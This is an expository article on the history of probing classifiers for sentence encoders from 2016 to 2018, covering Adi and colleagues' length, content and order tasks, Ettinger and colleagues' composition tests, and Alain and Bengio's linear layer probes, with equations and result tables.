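# Diagnostic classifiers and auxiliary prediction tasks for sentence encoders, 2016 to 2018

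## Sentence encoders before 2016 and the idea of reading them with a classifier

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a chosen property of an input from the internal vectors of a neural network. The network's weights stay frozen while the classifier learns. If a classifier can use these vectors to predict the number of words in sentences outside its training data, then the vectors contain information about sentence length. Several research groups introduced the method in 2016 under different names, and by 2018 it was a common way to study neural networks for language.

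Much of the early work concerned sentence encoders, which are networks or rules that turn a sentence of any length into one vector of fixed length, called the sentence embedding. These vectors are convenient because any standard classifier accepts a fixed-length list of numbers as input. However, nobody decides in advance what each number should represent, and their meanings aren't apparent from reading the list.

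### From word vectors to sentence vectors

Vectors for single words came first. Programs such as word2vec give every word in a vocabulary a few hundred numbers and adjust them over a large body of text, so that a word's vector helps to predict the neighbouring words or the neighbours help to predict the word. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The simplest sentence encoder then averages the vectors $w_1, \dots, w_n$ of the words in the sentence:

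$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i$$

A bag-of-vectors embedding is the average of a sentence's word vectors. It ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same embedding. Some papers call it CBOW, after one of the word2vec training methods, although the average and the training method are different.

A recurrent network does take order into account. It reads one word at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector that it updates at every step from the new word and the previous state. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, gave an early account of such a network, in which the hidden units feed back into themselves. In its simple form the update is

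$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the vector of the current word and $W$ and $U$ are weight matrices that stay the same at every step. The last state, $h_n$, depends on all the words and on their order, and can serve as the sentence embedding.

Simple recurrent networks are hard to train over long stretches of text, because the error signal that travels back through the steps tends to vanish or explode. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997, adds a memory cell $c_t$ to the hidden state. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, set out its update, which in slightly different letters reads

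$$c_t = k_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element, and $g_t$ is the new content. The network computes the gates $k_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$, which are vectors of values between 0 and 1, from the current word and the previous hidden state. They control, respectively, how much of the old cell is kept, how much new content is added and how much of the cell passes to the hidden state. Because the cell changes by addition, the error signal can pass back through many steps without shrinking. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), from 2014, is a simpler variant without a separate cell. It computes a candidate state and moves the hidden state part of the way towards it, with a gate that sets how far.

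A recurrent network needs a task to learn from. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder network turns a sentence into a vector, and the decoder network produces a sentence from that vector, such as a translation. The two networks learn together. After training, one can discard the decoder and keep the encoder as a general tool. If the decoder's task is to reproduce the input sentence, the model is an autoencoder and needs no labelled data.

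Skip-thought, the best-known general encoder of the time, also learns from raw text, but its decoders produce the neighbours of the sentence. Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Skip-Thought Vectors*, encoded each sentence $s_i$ of a book with a GRU, took the last hidden state $h_i$ as its embedding, and gave $h_i$ to two decoders, one for the sentence before and one for the sentence after. Training maximised

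$$\sum_t \log P(w_{i+1}^t \mid w_{i+1}^{<t}, h_i) + \sum_t \log P(w_{i-1}^t \mid w_{i-1}^{<t}, h_i)$$

that is, the log-probability of every word in both neighbours, given the earlier words of that neighbour and the embedding. The corpus held 74 million sentences from 11,038 novels, and each model took about two weeks to train.

### What downstream scores left open

Researchers judged these encoders by how useful their vectors were in other tasks, which the field calls downstream tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive, whether two sentences are paraphrases, or whether one sentence follows from another (entailment). Kiros and colleagues froze their encoder and trained linear models on its vectors for eight such tasks. Hill, Cho and Korhonen (2016), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Sentences from Unlabelled Data*, used the same procedure on six classification tasks to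 compare a wide range of encoders. Part of their results, in per cent correct, looks like this:

| Encoder | Film reviews | Paraphrase | Question type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts, no neural network | 73.7 | 73.6 | 85.0 |
| Sum of word2vec (CBOW) vectors | 73.6 | 67.6 | 82.2 |
| Autoencoder that repairs scrambled sentences | 67.6 | 76.4 | 77.6 |
| Skip-thought | 76.5 | 73.0 | 92.2 |

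The best encoder depends on the task. On paraphrase detection, skip-thought did slightly worse than plain word counts, and the autoencoder that ranked first was last on film reviews. Hill and colleagues also tested the vectors without a classifier, by comparing the angle between two sentence vectors with human ratings of how related the sentences were. The ranking changed again, and shallow models that add up word vectors did better than the deep ones.

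It is hard to tell from these scores what information the vectors contain. Skip-thought leads word counts by about three points on film reviews, which could be because its vectors record word order, and so capture negation, or because they record which words tend to occur in gloomy passages of novels. Its vectors also had 4,800 dimensions, against 500 for the summed word vectors, which gives a classifier more to work with. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) made this complaint about the whole practice in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, arguing that the comparison is coarse, reveals little about the kind of information in the vector, and does not lead to conclusions that generalise.

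Errors are as hard to interpret as successes. Kiros and colleagues reported a pair of sentences, one about a person performing tricks on a motorcycle and the other stating that "the performer is tricking a person on a motorcycle". Human raters put their relatedness at 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the model predicted 4.4. We cannot tell from the score whether the embedding had lost who did what to whom, or had kept this information but the linear model on top had not learned to weigh it.

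The procedure already had nearly all the parts of a probe, with a simple classifier on top of a frozen encoder. In 2016, researchers changed the label. They replaced useful tasks, which draw on many abilities at once, with properties such as sentence length. Nobody needs a neural network to compute these properties, but researchers chose them because each isolates one kind of information.

### The recipe and its two inferences

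Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers*, a later review of the method, wrote the recipe down in general form. For a sentence encoder it comes to this, with $f$ for the encoder, $x$ for a sentence, $z$ for the property and $g$ for the probe:

1. Train $f$ on its own task, or take a finished encoder, and freeze its weights.
2. Collect sentences with labels for $z$ and run them through $f$, which gives pairs $(f(x), z)$.
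3. Train $g$ on one part of the pairs so as to minimise $\sum_i \ell\big(g(f(x_i)), z_i\big)$, where the loss $\ell$ measures the error of each prediction. Only the weights of $g$ change.
4. Measure accuracy on the $m$ pairs set aside for testing, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[g(f(x_i)) = z_i]$, the share of correct predictions.
5. Compare this accuracy with a baseline.

The usual choice for $g$ is a linear probe, which computes one score per class, $w_c \cdot f(x) + b_c$, and picks the class with the highest score. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe adds at least one non-linear hidden layer and can therefore learn more complicated relations. The simplest baseline always predicts the most frequent class. This baseline matters because, if nine in ten examples share a label, a classifier that ignores the vector is right 90 per cent of the time. A more demanding baseline runs the same probe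 on an encoder with random weights.

Researchers infer from a high score that the representation encodes the property, and from a low score that it does not. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) give the first inference as the standard reading in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*. Adi and colleagues made the second the premise of their method. They wrote that if one cannot train a classifier to predict a property from the vector, then the vector does not encode it, and added in brackets "or rather, not encoded in a useful way".

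The qualification in brackets is needed because failure is much weaker evidence than success. A good score on unseen sentences shows that some function recovers $z$ from $f(x)$, which is enough to show that the information is present. Showing that it is absent would require ruling out every function, and the experiment tries only those that one type of classifier can learn from one set of examples. For example, suppose that a property holds exactly when two numbers in the vector have the same sign. A linear probe cannot separate the two cases with a single straight cut, but an MLP probe can separate them. A low score therefore shows only that this kind of probe, with this amount of data, did not learn to predict the property.

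A probe's success shows that a property is decodable, meaning that the probe can predict it from the representation. Belinkov and Glass pointed out in their 2019 survey, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, that this does not imply that the network uses the property, in the sense that its own output depends on it. Belinkov later judged that early work had largely taken this implication for granted.

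### Earlier attempts to read a network

The difference between the information that can be decoded from a network's states and the information the network uses was visible long before 2016. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) trained a network with 70 hidden units to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar with 23 vocabulary items and nested relative clauses. Elman then froze the weights, recorded the hidden state after every word and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The second component marked whether the main subject was singular or plural. For "boy who boys chase chases boy" and its plural counterpart, the paths through the state space stayed apart across the whole relative clause and converged after the main verb, when number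 no longer mattered.

The network also kept successive relative clauses distinct even where the prediction task did not require it. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had already grouped similar hidden states and found that the states encode information about the entire path through a small grammar. Elman remarked that networks of this type carry such distinctions even when they do not use them for the task. A probe would detect these distinctions whether or not the network used them.

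Elman's analysis depended on looking at plots. Principal components are ranked by how much of the variance in the states they capture, but a property of interest may lie in a direction with little variance. Elman had to go down to the eleventh component to see how the network represented embedded clauses. The method also does not give a score for comparing two networks.

Karpathy and colleagues looked at single memory cells instead. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel, then coloured the text by the value of one cell at a time. One cell started high on each new line and decayed with every character, so it in effect counted line length. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or grew stronger with the indentation of the code. The quotation cell held its value for about 230 characters, although training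 had passed the error signal back over only 100. In these examples a property happens to sit in one cell. Elman had warned that this is not guaranteed, since a distributed representation spreads a property over many units. Adi and colleagues also objected that such methods depend on the particular model and do not carry over to arbitrary representations. For example, an average of word vectors has no memory cells to inspect.

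In image recognition, Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, came closer to a probe. For each layer of a trained network, they measured the similarity between inputs with a Gaussian kernel, kept the $d$ leading principal components of the resulting space, and measured the error $e(d)$ of a linear model fitted to them. Deeper layers reached a low error with fewer components, so the task became simpler from layer to layer. They only used the labels that the network had been trained to predict, so they did not test what else the layers encoded.

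Two papers at the same conference in 2015 applied the full method to static word vectors, in which each word has the same vector in every sentence. Both trained classifiers to predict labels that had not been used to train the vectors. Belinkov calls them perhaps the first probing studies.

Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers on the vectors of single words in seven languages to predict part of speech, case, gender, number and tense, along with facts about the word's place in the sentence. Köhn chose linear classifiers because they divide the space into exactly one convex region per class, so high accuracy means that the members of a class lie together in one region. Köhn compared each score with a lower limit, the accuracy of always predicting the most frequent class, and an upper limit, the accuracy of giving each word its own most frequent label. The upper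 limit exists because a classifier without the context cannot distinguish, for example, the present tense of "put" from the past. The better vectors came near the upper limit on all the tasks.

Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, tried to recover facts about countries and cities from word2vec vectors. The labels came from a database, and the classifier was tested on unseen countries. On yes-or-no facts about countries, such as membership of an organisation, always giving the more common answer was right 86 per cent of the time. The classifier reached 90 per cent, and a model that received the database entries as input reached 96. The gain looks small because most of the answers are "no". On the F-score, which gives no credit for correct "no" answers, the three methods scored 0.13, 0.51 and 0.77 respectively.

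The classifier did worse than the baseline on the numeric codes that an international standard assigns to countries, which are arbitrary and leave no trace in how people write. It did well on telephone calling codes, which look equally arbitrary but follow geography. Those that begin with 2, for example, are mostly African. A classifier can therefore guess a country's code from information about its location, so its success is no evidence that the vector stores the code itself. The same doubt applies to any probe whose target property is correlated with another.

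### Three names for one method

At least three papers in 2016 extended this approach from word vectors to whole networks. In August, Adi and colleagues tested sentence embeddings for length, word content and word order, using what they called auxiliary prediction tasks, which exist only to examine what an embedding contains. In October, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached linear classifiers to the layers of image networks. They called these classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places without affecting it. In December, at a workshop in Barcelona, Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016), in *Diagnostic Classifiers*, studied networks that read nested arithmetic expressions. A diagnostic classifier is a probe that predicts, at each time step, a value the network should be tracking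 if a given hypothesis about its procedure is right. The journal version, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018), *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, made the name widely known.

The groups seem to have worked mostly independently. Adi and colleagues discuss Elman and Karpathy as forerunners but do not discuss Köhn or Gupta. Alain and Bengio name Montavon and colleagues as the closest earlier work. They otherwise survey research on images and do not mention classifiers on sentence embeddings. By 2019, surveys by Belinkov and Glass and by Alishahi and colleagues were listing "auxiliary tasks", "diagnostic classifiers" and "probing" as names for the same technique, of which "probing" has lasted.

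## Predicting length, words and word order from a sentence vector, August 2016

Adi and colleagues ran the first large test of the method on sentence embeddings, training probes to predict sentence length, word content and word order. The labels follow directly from the text, so they need no manual annotation and contain no errors.

### The tasks and the probe

Adi and colleagues trained their encoders on one million Wikipedia sentences of 5 to 70 words. They used 200,000 of the same sentences for the probing tasks, with 150,000 to train the probes, 25,000 to tune them and 25,000 to test them. They reused the training sentences to test each encoder on what were presumably its best embeddings.

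They compared bag-of-vectors encoders built on word2vec with LSTM autoencoders, each in five sizes from 100 to 1,000 dimensions. For the autoencoders, they also computed BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences the decoder's output shares with the original sentence.

The length task has eight classes, from 5–8 words up to 34–70 words. The shortest class is the most common, and a classifier that always predicts it is right 20.1 per cent of the time.

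In the word-content task, the probe receives a sentence vector and a word vector and predicts whether the word occurs in the sentence. Each sentence supplies one positive example, with a word picked from it at random, and one negative example, so guessing is right half of the time. Adi and colleagues found that when the negative word could be any absent word from the corpus, the probes tended to memorise which words were usually positive, without relating them to the sentence. They therefore only used a negative word if it was also the positive example for some other sentence. This makes memorising harder, but it doesn't balance the words completely. For example, "the" occurs in most sentences, so it can rarely be a negative example.

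In the word-order task, the probe receives the sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and predicts whether the two words are given in the order they appear in the sentence. Each pair is included once in order and once flipped, so guessing is again correct 50 per cent of the time.

The probe was an MLP. Adi and colleagues tried one, two and three hidden layers with several widths and activation functions, and settled on one hidden layer as wide as the input. A linear probe could not have solved the content task in this form. Its score for a sentence vector $s$ and a word vector $w$ is $a \cdot s + b \cdot w + c$, so the sentence and the word contribute separately. Suppose $s_1$ contains "cat" but not "dog", and $s_2$ contains "dog" but not "cat". The probe should score ($s_1$, cat) and ($s_2$, dog) above zero, and ($s_1$, dog) and ($s_2$, cat) below zero. But the first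 two scores have the same total as the last two, because each total includes both sentences and both words once, so one total cannot be positive while the other is negative. A linear probe would fail on the order task for the same reason.

### Results by size and encoder

The LSTM embeddings did well on length and order. When the embeddings had enough dimensions, the probes assigned 82 to 87 per cent of sentences to the right length class. With 1,000-dimensional embeddings, they got the order right for 91 per cent of word pairs.

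The bag-of-vectors embeddings, which average a sentence's word vectors, reached 45 to 65 per cent accuracy on length and 70 per cent on order. Adi and colleagues had not expected an average to encode length, and averaging discards word order.

The ranking of the encoders reversed on word content. Averaged word vectors with 100 or 300 dimensions beat the LSTM embeddings by a wide margin, but the averages scored worse at higher dimensions. The LSTM's content score rose up to 750 dimensions and fell at 1,000, although BLEU kept rising. Adi and colleagues suggested that a large decoder becomes a good enough language model to fill in many words by itself, so the embedding can hold less information about them. They concluded that BLEU is a poor guide to encoder quality.

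It may seem odd that an average keeps the identity of its words. The reason is that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Take word vectors with the same norm $r$ (the length of the vector as an arrow) and random directions in $d$ dimensions. If a word $w$ is one of the $n$ words in a sentence, this adds $r^2/n$ to the product $w \cdot s$. The other words add noise of about $r^2/\sqrt{nd}$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

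$$\frac{r^2/n}{r^2/\sqrt{nd}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With 300 dimensions, it is about 3.9 for 20 words and about 2.2 for 60 words. Real word vectors are not random, but every encoder's content scores did fall as sentences got longer.

A single content score also hides large differences between words. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of sentence embedding models using prediction tasks in natural language processing*, re-examined their results and found that word frequency affects the content scores and that the distance between two words affects the order scores. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Bag-of-n-grams Representation's Properties Based on Textual Reconstruction*, reran the tasks on sums of word vectors trained to reproduce the sentence. Their probe was right 97 per cent of the time for the hundred most common words, but only 60 per cent for words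 ranked between 500 and 1,000.

### Why an average reveals the number of words

Particular words might indicate a sentence's length, since long sentences probably contain more words like "which". To test this, Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one from the dictionary and ran the length task again on the averaged word vectors. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the identity of the words cannot be the main source of length information. They then plotted the norm of the average against sentence length and found that it shrinks as sentences get longer, which they believed was one of the main reasons for the high scores.

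The shrinking follows from a short calculation. Treat the word vectors $w_1, \dots, w_n$ as independent random vectors with mean zero and expected squared norm $\sigma^2$. The expected squared norm of their average $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_{i} \mathbb{E}\|w_i\|^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbb{E}[w_i \cdot w_j]\Big) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + 0}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The second sum is zero on average because the vectors are independent and centred on zero. The typical norm is thus $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the average of 5 word vectors has about twice the norm of the average of 20, and halving it again takes 80. The norm should therefore distinguish lengths better among short sentences than among long ones, as Adi and colleagues observed.

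Adding the vectors without dividing by $n$ gives an expected squared norm of $n\sigma^2$, which grows with length. Huang and colleagues found this growth in their summed vectors, and their probe assigned 66 per cent of sentences to the correct length class.

The assumption of a zero mean is the weak point of the calculation. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, measured several sets of word vectors and found that the words in each set share a large common component $\mu$, the mean of all the vectors. With this component, the formula becomes

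$$\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}\|w - \mu\|^2}{n}$$

For 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors (the word2vec variant that Adi and colleagues used) trained on Wikipedia, the average norm was 2.32 and the norm of $\mu$ was 1.25. With these values, the formula gives a norm of about 1.5 for 5 words and 1.3 for 20. The norm still falls with length, but the signal is much weaker than in the zero-mean case, since the 5-word norm is about 15 per cent larger than the 20-word norm instead of twice as large. This estimate is rough because it counts every word in the vocabulary once, while real text repeats the common ones.

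A linear probe would find little length information in these averages if the words themselves carry no clue to length. The expected value of the average is $\mu$ at every length, so the expected score of a linear probe is the same at every length. Only the spread around $\mu$ changes, and a probe needs a non-linear function to measure spread.

Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, tested directly how much of the information is in the norm. They averaged GloVe vectors, which come from counts of how often words occur together, and trained an MLP probe to predict sentence length in six classes. Then they damaged the vectors in two ways and retrained the probe each time. To remove the information in the norm, they kept each vector's direction and gave it a random norm. To remove the information in the direction, they drew a random vector and scaled it to the original norm. They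 scored the probe by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and averaged over 50 training runs:

| GloVe average | AUC for sentence length |
|---|---|
| Intact | 0.948 |
| Norm randomised | 0.938 |
| Direction randomised, norm kept | 0.548 |
| Both randomised | 0.500 |

The norm alone carries some information about length, since 0.548 is significantly above chance. But removing the norm lowers the probe's score by only 0.01, which weakens Adi and colleagues' explanation, at least for GloVe vectors and natural sentences.

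The common component $\mu$ could reconcile the two results. As more words go into the average, their differences cancel and the average turns towards $\mu$. With the skip-gram figures above, the angle between the average and $\mu$ is about 35 degrees for 5 words and 19 degrees for 20. Randomising the norm does not change this angle. Consistent with this, Klubička and Kelleher found that after scaling all the GloVe averages to the same norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates still had a correlation of −0.70 with sentence length. The cancelling that Adi and colleagues described may well be the right mechanism, with the norm as only one of its effects.

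The calculation does not apply to every encoder. Klubička and Kelleher also averaged the output vectors of BERT, a 2018 language model that computes a new vector for each word in its context. The intact averages scored 0.973 on length, but the norm alone scored only 0.505. Recording length directly helps an autoencoder, because its decoder has to stop at the right point. *SPARTA* (2025) found that one of the 768 coordinates in the text autoencoder SONAR had a correlation of −0.96 with text length.

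### Word order without a record of order

Adi and colleagues suspected that the probe scored 70 per cent on word order for the bag-of-vectors encoder because it had learned general patterns of English. For example, "the" usually comes before "of" in a sentence that starts with its subject. When they trained the probe on the two word vectors alone, without the sentence vector, the bag-of-vectors encoder's score dropped by only about 3 points, while the LSTM's score dropped a lot.

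The 3 points may come from which words occur together. If a sentence contains both "he" and "is", the usual order is "he is", but the presence of "why" makes "is he" more likely. An average reflects the presence of "why", so it can help the probe without containing any information about order.

The baseline for this task is therefore the score from the word pair alone, which was about 67 per cent for the averages, rather than 50. By that standard, the averages encode almost nothing about order. Huang and colleagues later got similar scores from sums of word vectors, with 73 per cent for neighbouring words and 83 per cent for words with three others between them. Their RNN encoder scored 78 per cent overall. Without a test on the word pairs alone, it is unclear how much of these scores comes from the sentence.

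In another control, Adi and colleagues shuffled the words in every sentence and repeated all the tasks without retraining the encoders. Shuffling prevents the classifier from using typical English word order in the order task. The averaged word vectors dropped to chance on order, but their length and content scores stayed the same because shuffling doesn't change an average. The LSTM scores stayed close to those for normal sentences on every task, with a small drop on order.

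The encoders had seen only the original sentences in training, but the LSTM encoded the shuffled versions nearly as well, so prior exposure explains little of the quality of its embeddings. The decoder did much worse on the shuffled sentences, with BLEU falling from 32.5 to 8.2 at 1,000 dimensions. Adi and colleagues concluded that the encoder is a general sequence encoder and that most of the knowledge of English is in the discarded decoder.

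Skip-thought, which learns to predict the neighbouring sentences, behaved differently:

| Skip-thought, per cent correct | Length | Word content | Word order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sentences | 82.1 | 79.7 | 81.1 |
| Shuffled sentences | 68.2 | 76.4 | 76.5 |

The largest drop is on length, although shuffling doesn't change the number of words. Adi and colleagues inferred that the skip-thought encoder is specialised for natural text. The two encoders also differ in training corpus, network type and size, so the training task may not be the cause of the difference.

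### Sentences in which the words give nothing away

In the same month, at a workshop in Berlin, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, proposed using the method to study meaning, in particular composition, the process by which the meaning of a sentence follows from its parts. Natural text is a poor test of composition because a classifier can often guess the answer from the words alone. They cited a finding that checking for a negation identifies 86.4 per cent of the contradictions in SICK, a standard collection of sentence pairs.

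Their solution was to build sentences in which the words are almost constant and only the meaning varies. One proposed task is to determine whether the professor is the agent of "recommend", meaning the one who recommends. "The professor recommended the student" is a positive example and "the student recommended the professor" is a negative one. Passives and relative clauses make it harder to rely on word position. For example, "the professor that liked the school recommended the researcher" contains the sequence "the school recommended", although it is the professor who recommends.

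A second task concerns the scope of a negation, meaning the part of the sentence it applies to. A recommendation takes place in "the professor that did not like the school recommended the researcher", but not in "the professor that liked the school did not recommend the researcher". Detecting the word "not" doesn't help, since both sentences contain it. The verb form is still a small clue, because English uses "recommend" after "did not" and "recommended" otherwise.

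Ettinger and colleagues only ran a small pilot and did not test negation. They used logistic regression, a linear classifier, with 1,000 sentences for training and 500 for testing. A linear probe was sufficient because each task was about one fixed word or category, so the classifier did not have to match a sentence with a changing word. They compared skip-thought with averages of GloVe vectors and of Paragram vectors, which come from training on paraphrases:

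| Task, per cent correct | GloVe average | Paragram average | Skip-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "school" | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Contains a word for a human | 99.9 | 90.5 | 99.0 |
| "School" is the agent | 48.0 | 48.6 | 91.2 |

For the task about humans, none of the human nouns in the test sentences had appeared in training, so the probe had to learn the category. In the agent task, every sentence contained "school", and the averaged word vectors scored at chance, as expected from the design. Skip-thought scored 91 per cent, but this may not show composition, because the sentences varied only between active and passive. Ettinger and colleagues pointed out that simple word-order rules could solve such a task.

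The same group and a fourth author published a much larger version two years later. In *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) wrote a program that uses fixed rules to turn a description of an event into a sentence. The description specifies the verb, agent, patient (the one acted upon), tense, voice and any relative clause. The labels follow from the description, so nobody has to annotate the sentences. All the nouns refer to humans, and any of them can be the agent or patient of any verb that takes both, so plausibility gives no clue to their roles either.

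For the role task, the probe receives a noun, a verb and the sentence vector, and predicts whether the noun is the agent of the verb. None of the noun-verb pairs in the test appeared in training. For the negation task, it receives a verb and predicts whether the verb is negated, in sentences such as "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping". The adverbs prevent the probe from simply relying on whether the verb is next to "not", and the test sentences use adverbs that did not appear in training.

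The 2018 study also adopted the word-content and word-order tasks, along with the MLP probe from Adi and colleagues. Each probe trained on 4,000 examples. Guessing is right half of the time on every task:

| Encoder, per cent correct | Two words present | Order | Agent | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-vectors | 97.1 | 55.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Autoencoder that repairs scrambled sentences | 79.8 | 92.9 | 63.7 | 99.0 |
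| Skip-thought, forward | 88.1 | 93.2 | 62.3 | 96.6 |
| Skip-thought, both directions | 79.4 | 88.7 | 63.2 | 74.7 |
| InferSent | 70.1 | 86.4 | 50.1 | 97.2 |

Ettinger and colleagues used the bag-of-vectors encoder to check whether the words alone could help predict the answer to a task that depends on structure. If they could, the encoder would score above chance. Its accuracy on word order fell from 70 per cent in the study by Adi and colleagues to 55 per cent, while the other encoders stayed far above that. This is better evidence that recurrent encoders record the word order of the particular sentence.

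Word order alone was not enough to identify the agent. No encoder scored above 64 per cent, and InferSent was at chance, even though it was trained on labelled examples of entailment, a task that seems to require working out who did what to whom. Skip-thought scored 62 or 63 per cent, down from 91 in the pilot. The two tasks also differ in vocabulary and type of probe, but the drop fits the suspicion that the earlier score came from word order.

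The high scores on negation are less impressive than they look. Ettinger and colleagues suspected that the encoders simply connect "not" with the next verb, however many adverbs come between. This would also explain the weaker result for bidirectional skip-thought, since half of its vector comes from reading the sentence backwards, which puts the verb before the negation. Another possible reason they gave is that each direction has only half of the dimensions.

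### How to read a low score

Adi and colleagues acknowledged that length, content and order are surface properties, that their tasks have no direct link to any application, and that the results might not hold for other datasets. They were less cautious in expecting the LSTM encoder to transfer well to other kinds of text as long as the vocabulary stays stable, since the only unusual text they tried was shuffled Wikipedia. Conneau and colleagues redesigned the length and content tasks in 2018, and *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) still uses the redesigned versions.

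The more serious difficulty is Adi and colleagues' premise that a property is not usefully encoded if a probe fails to predict it. They tied "useful" to how people are likely to use the representation, usually as input to another small classifier.

Adi and colleagues' results on word content suggest that a low score can depend heavily on the classifier. Averaged word vectors scored lower at higher dimensions, which the paper listed among the properties of the embeddings. But the signal-to-noise ratio $\sqrt{d/n}$ suggests that larger vectors should make words easier to identify. The classifier also grew with its input. The first layer of the content probe has 600 × 600 weights, or 360,000, for embeddings of 300 dimensions and 4 million for 1,000 dimensions, with the same 300,000 training examples. The larger probe may have been harder to train. This could also account for part of the LSTM's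 drop at 1,000 dimensions, which Adi and colleagues attributed to the decoder, since the averages also got worse and have no decoder.

Results from 2018 support the same conclusion. Ettinger and colleagues used averages with 2,400 dimensions, and their probe identified single words with 100 per cent accuracy and pairs with 97.1 per cent. Their test vocabulary had only 14 words, which made the task much easier, so the evidence isn't conclusive. It does show that an MLP can identify words from an average with many dimensions.

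Adi and colleagues searched for the classifier that scored best. Ettinger and colleagues wanted a simple one, arguing that if only a complex classifier can extract a property, the classifier may be reconstructing it from other information in the vector. From 2019 on, the main dispute about MLP probes was whether they do this.

A more powerful network can recover a great deal from a sentence vector. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained two networks of 220 million parameters each to rebuild short texts from their embeddings. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the output matched the original, ignoring capitals and white space, for 24.5 per cent of general instructions and 47.4 per cent of instructions about health. An exact match requires every word in the right order, so if a small probe had failed to predict word order from the same vectors, that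 would not have shown that the order was missing.

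## Linear probes on every layer of an image classifier, October 2016

Alain and Bengio attached separate linear classifiers to many layers of image-recognition networks to measure how much easier the task becomes from one layer to the next. They deliberately chose weak classifiers, whereas Adi and colleagues, two months earlier, had looked for the classifier that could extract the most information from a sentence vector.

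Each layer of an image-classification network computes a new list of numbers, called features, from the previous layer's features. The last layer is a linear classifier that picks one of the classes. Alain and Bengio in effect asked how well this classifier would do if it used the features of an earlier layer instead.

### The probe and what it predicts

For the features $h_k$ of layer $k$ and a task with $D$ classes, the probe is

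$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_k h_k + b_k)$$

The linear probe computes $W_k h_k + b_k$, which gives one score per class. The softmax function turns each score $z_c$ into a probability, $e^{z_c}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives to the correct class.

Normally, a classifier's gradients pass back into the layers below and change their weights. Alain and Bengio blocked the gradients at the point where the probe reads the features, so training a probe changes only $W_k$ and $b_k$, and the network learns as it would without probes. One can therefore train the probes alongside the network or add them to a trained one.

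The training problem is convex. For an example of class $y$, with $w_j$ for the weights of class $j$, the loss is

$$\log \sum_{j} e^{w_j \cdot h + b_j} - (w_y \cdot h + b_y)$$

The first term is a convex function of the weights and the second is linear, so their difference is convex and training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. If one layer scores better than another, the difference should therefore come from the features and not from the probe's starting weights.

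The probes predict the same classes as the network. Alain and Bengio said that any label could be used, but they did not test for an auxiliary property such as sentence length. A high score near the end is expected, since training pushes the last layer towards features that suit a linear classifier. Training doesn't directly do this to the middle layers, so the interesting result is how the score changes from layer to layer.

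The score measures linear separability, which *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) defines as the highest accuracy a linear classifier can reach on a representation.

### More convenient, with no more information

Alain and Bengio motivated the method with an apparent contradiction. Let $Y$ be the label, $X$ the image and $H_k$ the features of layer $k$. The mutual information $I(Y;H)$ is the amount by which knowing $H$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. If each layer depends only on the one before, the data processing inequality states that

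$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;H_1) \ge I(Y;H_2) \ge \dots$$

Linear probes do better on later layers, even though a layer cannot add information about the label. Their scores therefore measure how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a layer, not how much information the layer contains.

Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a picture of a lion and a hex dump of the image file, which is a printout of the file's bytes. The dump contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture lets a person notice the lion in time to escape.

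Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned the idea into a definition. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that an observer is able to use. In simplified notation, they define

$$L(X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(Y \mid X)\big], \qquad U(X) = L(\varnothing) - L(X)$$

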